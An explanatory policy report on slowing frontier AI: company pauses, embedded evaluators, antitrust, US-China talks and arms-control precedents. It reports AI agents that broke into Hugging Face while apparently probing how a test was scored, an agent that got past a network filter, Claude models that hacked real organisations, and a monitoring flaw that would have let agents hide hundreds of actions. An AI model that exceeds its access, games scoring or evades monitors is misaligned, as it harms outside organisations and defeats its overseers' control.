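Chinese officials have not offered to match an American slowdown, and they object to the measures that would protect the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejects the accusations about distillation and threatens "countermeasures" if the United States uses those accusations to contain China. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies now call theft. Measures that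 protect the American lead might therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but also make an agreement harder to reach.

### What one country could do alone

The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought have set out ways for the United States to pace its own companies. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has compared limits on chips with limits based on each company's risk. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also want American companies to pace their development if no deal with China is possible, and they argue that distillation is the form of Chinese dependence most worth fixing.

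Testing, audits and embedded evaluators would reduce the American lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that specific safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that meant 2% of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days. The United States could also delay releases by several months or give up a moderate share of its compute, and could reverse either step if China began to catch up. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends closing gaps in chip controls and having intelligence agencies independently monitor foreign compute, which would help the government notice in time if China were catching up.

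Rules that slow progress every year are harder for a country to sustain alone. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model can help build its successor. This might slow American companies by about 20%, or 2.4 months a year, which would use up a seven-month lead in about three years if China kept its speed, and in nearly six if China slowed by half as much.

A complete halt would use up the lead much sooner. Chinese companies could probably match existing American models in about seven months, partly by copying them. To go further, they would need their own discoveries and chips, which on IFP's figures might hold them back until about the thirteenth month. An American halt of much more than a year, such as Fithian's ten-year pause, would therefore need China's agreement.

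Any plan to keep a dangerous system from being built at all would depend on the American lead. If American companies developed a model that nobody could control and refused to run it, a Chinese company might build something similar six to nine months later. The United States would have that long to find a defence or persuade China to stop.

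## What AI companies have done when restraint was costly

An American company that slows down for a few weeks risks losing ground to its American rivals well before it loses any to China. OpenAI and Anthropic took that risk several times in 2026. By then, both had made their written promises to stop partly conditional on what competitors did.

### Promises to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to use stronger safeguards for more capable models and not to release a model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready. Other companies followed, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework. The promises were easy to keep at first because no model was close to the most dangerous levels.

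As its models became more capable, Anthropic loosened some of its safety commitments. It had promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning-sign tests, before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

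In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake* describes this as a shift from a unilateral hard stop to a more flexible system of roadmaps and reports, and criticizes the fact that nobody outside the company has the authority to stop it.

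Anthropic's reasoning fits the models of racing, in which a side that holds back alone can end up with its worst outcome. But a promise that applies only while the company has a significant lead gives no protection in a close race, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

Anthropic and OpenAI each took a position that did not require any developer to stop first. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

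### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with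 four firms*.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to attack its own research environments in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. The company said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

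OpenAI was also slowing work on GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is good evidence that a written policy can affect what a company does. But less than four weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

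The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. In its November statement on superintelligence, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It doesn't say there when the pause ended or what it had to show first.

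On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving a nearly finished product is a substantial sacrifice because the company has already paid for most of the work. However, OpenAI continued the series, and Hong's tests of AI on real work later included GPT-6.2 Astra.

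### Anthropic's suspended training

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

Anthropic's pause also followed incidents during tests. In three hacking tests, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured outside test environment and broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic says the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for all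 these tests.

Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks it also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring, OODA Loop reports. In April, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to a company-wide security effort that took priority over research where necessary, according to Gizmodo.

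Anthropic kept building more capable models. It finished training three unreleased ones between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at twice their earlier rate over the same period. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the policy.

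### What the other companies did

Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, but both kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

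OpenAI and Anthropic didn't start a general pause. Their rivals' releases probably resulted from work that started months earlier, so those releases don't prove that the rivals took advantage of the two companies.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely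 more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay could halve its lead.

Anthropic made this decision around the time of its stock market debut, when slowing down might have worried new investors. But better protection for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property. Outsiders can't easily check how long the decision delayed Anthropic, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start. A company that delays pretraining can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

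Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capability research, and acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60-day minimum he wants the law to require. If each generation takes 26 weeks and research continues at half speed during the wait, this adds one week to each generation and cuts the pace by less than 4%. The wait is more useful as a test of whether Anthropic can follow such a rule than as a way to slow AI.

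These cases show that AI companies sometimes hold back despite competition. OpenAI stopped work on its best models while rivals kept releasing theirs, and Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to. But each company decided alone and could restart whenever it chose. Most of the pauses followed incidents, and the ones with known lengths lasted only weeks. A company whose agents break into other companies' systems also has ordinary reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. It might act differently if a model seemed dangerous but had done no harm, and if waiting meant falling permanently behind. Companies may also hold back less often than the public record suggests, because they are more likely to announce a pause than a decision not to pause.

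### How embedded evaluation has worked

Outsiders could learn more about such decisions from embedded evaluators. When Amodei promised in September to let evaluators into Anthropic, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and also spoke of "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could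 redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack got only six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

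In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access, roughly what Amodei had promised, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If Anthropic redacts their findings, METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the missing information. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

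OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those of two of Anthropic's evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
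| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and only approved staff may speak freely to it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
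| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Several AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

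In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also reports objections from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The firings could make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell assessors.

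Money can limit an evaluator's independence too. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

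Even an independent evaluator may be unable to show the public its evidence. In a METR study of Anthropic's AI-assisted research, separate from the embedded programme, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, Infobae reports. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the full details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A regulator with access to the unredacted report could check it without revealing those details to rivals.

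Evaluators have given the public useful information that companies might not have published themselves. For coordinated restraint, their most important job is to assure one company that another has really slowed down, and they haven't yet done that.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

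- Internal controls would monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team would check that the controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board would oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

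The companies would also meet to set standards and best practices. The Accord isn't legally binding. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but the companies are committed to them regardless. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't establish a common auditor or require a single method of testing.

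The Accord had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But a company could comply fully with all four layers and still race, because none of them limits how fast it may develop AI or sets conditions under which it must stop.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

An agreement to pause would be legally riskier than the Accord. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop work on any model that could help design a pandemic virus, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they develop and sell, which American antitrust law generally forbids.

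Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering the justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way.

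Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members on the ground that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a global catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

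The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would then study the danger and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

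- Each company decides for itself under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement, and the pauses of 2026 were of this kind.
- The companies sign a pausing agreement. Felstead considers this much riskier.
- Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
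- The law requires companies to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Companies that don't trust each other need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for defection. Felstead points out that these same features would prove in court that an agreement existed. A voluntary arrangement without them therefore carries the least legal risk, but it is also the least reliable when companies are racing.

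Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue new guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. The agencies had already opened a public inquiry into cooperation between competitors. Guidance would make companies less nervous, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead would keep any legal protection for safety coordination narrow, because companies could otherwise use it as cover for ordinary collusion. The exemption Amodei wants would carry the same risk. The European Union also bans agreements to limit production or technical development, so American permission might not be enough for companies that sell there.

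The simplest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. A company that obeyed such a law wouldn't be conspiring with its competitors. In June, Felstead thought this was the least likely solution in the near term.

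## What states have agreed, on AI and on earlier weapons

Congress could make American companies stop together, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. That would take an agreement between governments. So far, governments have agreed to study frontier AI, to discuss it and, in the case of the United States and China, to warn each other of serious incidents. None has promised another to limit how capable its AI becomes. States have made similar promises about weapons, with very mixed results.

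### Summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had correctly predicted that the summit wouldn't produce a new international regulatory framework. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models that were too risky, though each could decide what counted as too risky. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit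 in February 2026, along with dozens of other countries. None of these documents is legally binding. The most useful result may be the testing body that Britain announced in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, because an agreement on capability thresholds would need tests that several governments trust. The United States and Singapore were among its first partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Similar institutes in other countries now share their methods with it through an international network, the UK government says.

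In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members report every year, and a Global Dialogue where governments can discuss the reports. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarise evidence but can't tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, binds countries that ratify it. But it is mainly about human rights and democracy, it lets governments exempt national security, and it doesn't limit AI training.

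### The American-Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and each government published its own account.

The American readout announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese readout was vaguer. The passages quoted by War on the Rocks (2026) say the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", prevent its misuse together, and keep it under human control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had also accepted the term "super intelligence".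 Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating about AI far more capable than people.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The exchange on testing could matter most for restraint, because two governments can't share a capability threshold if they measure capabilities differently. But Bessent didn't mention a threshold. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries.

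Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". This would go further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

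However, no written statement after the talks included the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide, for example, whether a cyberattack on a power grid is a major military operation, and whether an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute counts as involved.

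Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In his APEC summit speech, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump's Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that China threatened countermeasures.

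The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear from public reports whether the round took place.

### Why a hotline isn't arms control

War on the Rocks classes the American-Chinese arrangement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. Arms control limits the weapons a state may have or use and often includes a way to check compliance, but this arrangement does neither. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including an agreement on how to handle incidents with autonomous weapons.

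The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But the hotline didn't limit either country's weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

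Confidence-building measures can prevent accidents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to keep encounters at sea from turning into fights. A channel for governments to tell each other about AI incidents could be similarly useful. Suppose agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might have blamed American military hackers, and a call from Washington could have reassured them. But OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents were probably behind the real attack, and with the same delay, Washington couldn't have explained the break-in any sooner. The channel would work better if companies had to monitor their models and report incidents quickly.

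States can also abandon these measures easily. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks notes that a departure from agreed behaviour can at least serve as an early warning, but that the talks may become an end in themselves.

The article gives reasons to doubt that arms control for AI is possible now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. AI has many civilian uses, cheating is hard to detect, and governments don't want to give up a military advantage they can't yet measure. These are good reasons for pessimism about limits on AI in existing weapons, since a missile with forbidden software looks the same as one without it. They are weaker reasons for pessimism about limits on very large training runs, because inspectors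 could probably find the chips.

If the AI race is a stag hunt, where each country prefers restraint as long as the other does the same, regular talks could help by making each more confident that the other will hold back. But talks won't stop a country that would gain by cheating.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to move from talks to an agreement among the G20, the group of the largest economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles:

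- People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believes, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also thinks that recursive self-improvement without human involvement is now much closer.

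The principles are much milder than the letter. A company could follow all four and still train as fast as it liked, unless the governments decided that staying in control sometimes means waiting. The institute was expected to propose technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December, and those may provide the details.

American opposition is the most obvious obstacle. In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That month all the G20 members, including Britain and China, endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles discourage new regulatory bodies for AI and ask governments to consider the cost of delaying new products.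 The leaders were due to adopt them formally at a summit in Miami, which had not yet taken place as of 4 December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The Carolina Principles aren't binding. They also allow new rules for problems that existing ones can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. Burnham could argue that loss of control during a company's internal tests is such a problem, because rules for banks or hospitals don't cover it.

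The G20 has long agreed about AI, but mostly in general terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that passages on AI governance never used the language of competition or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that countries can cooperate on AI despite their conflicts. It is weak evidence for restraint, since governments can easily agree to documents that require little of them. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact with human oversight at the 2025 summit. The United States boycotted that summit and Argentina quit the negotiations, but the remaining members still adopted a declaration. They could adopt a compact the same way in Manchester, but it would then leave out the United States, whose government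 has authority over Anthropic and OpenAI.

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect. That is a better precedent than most G20 statements because governments turned much of what they agreed into national rules for banks, but they did so after the banks had nearly collapsed. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, also see a crisis as a possible route to global coordination. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, argued in July that the world couldn't wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of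 next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026).

Britain also has to persuade countries that have started without it. In October, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain was noticeably absent. Britain was still considering how to legally require companies to report serious AI incidents, a duty close to what it wants other countries to accept.

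A coalition without the United States or China would have some influence because the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply essential chipmaking equipment or memory. But using that influence would mean threatening to withhold those supplies from much stronger countries, and Burnham has proposed nothing like that.

The wait until the summit may be the biggest problem. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent results suggest, models will handle tasks about ten times as long by then. Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

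### Three weapons treaties

Governments have negotiated much stricter limits on weapons than on AI. Three treaties are especially useful to compare because they differed widely in how members could check each other's compliance.

| Treaty | In force | Parties | Inspection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Nearly 190 | None | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme |
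| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | About 190 | Regular checks on states without nuclear weapons | Nine states now have nuclear weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States and the Soviet Union, then its successors | Intrusive until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the treaty later collapsed |

### A ban without inspectors

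The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. The United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, accepted a treaty without inspections.

By the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government was already building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Its scientists developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet programme at its peak. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 the biologist Vladimir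 Pasechnik defected and gave the West its first detailed account from a senior insider. Russia's president admitted the programme in 1992.

This history is a reason not to rely too much on whistleblowers. Most of the 60,000 people involved knew only their own part of the work, and the secret police watched them. If each had had even a small, independent chance of speaking out, the secret would probably have come out within days. Chinese researchers in a forbidden AI project might find it just as hard to speak out.

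The lack of inspection also hurt the side that kept its promise. Alibek said he believed for years that the United States was running a secret programme too, and the Americans had no agreed way to prove otherwise.

In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of American drug companies. AI companies could make the same objections. The objections would be strongest for research, because a team working on a forbidden algorithm looks like any other software team, just as a weapons laboratory can pass as a vaccine laboratory. The convention is a less discouraging precedent for large training runs, because a government can hide a fermenter in an ordinary building but would have trouble hiding 100,000 chips.

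### Inspection with unequal duties

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to get any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could get help with nuclear power.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty helped keep the number low, but so did the United States, which promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret weapons work.

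IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and try to detect the loss of that much within a month if it is in a form easy to use. At first, they mostly checked the sites that countries declared. Iraq took advantage of this, and inspectors learned the extent of its secret programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites. About 140 countries have adopted it.

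North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation isn't enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Governments tried threats, aid and negotiations for years, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement might catch a violator much closer to the end of its project, leaving other governments months to respond instead of 14 years.

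Like plutonium, advanced chips are scarce and countable, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while better algorithms may be cutting the compute needed for a given AI ability to a third each year. If the plutonium requirement had fallen that fast from 8 kilograms in 1970, it would have been 33 grams by 1975, and inspectors would have had to search far more places. Software is also easier to share than a bomb, because a company that gives away a model still has it.

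The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal bargain would be harder to repeat for AI. Countries could give up nuclear weapons without becoming poorer, and could still build nuclear power stations. Countries that gave up frontier AI could lose a large share of future growth, unless the leading countries sold it to them on reliable terms. Many non-nuclear states already complain that the five recognized nuclear powers have failed to disarm, and they might not trust a similar promise about AI. Neither the United States nor China would accept the lower tier, so a treaty between them would need more equal duties. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies the same training limits to both countries and gives only them initial seats on its Council.

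### Resident inspectors at a missile factory

The INF Treaty is closer to the American-Chinese problem because it was a bargain between rivals of similar strength. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles could reach a European capital in minutes. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

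Inspectors visited bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed. Up to 30 Americans lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage. The Americans measured vehicles leaving the factory and could use an X-ray scanner to check that a container didn't hold an SS-20. They could answer that question without studying the whole missile, and researchers want similar yes-or-no checks for AI.

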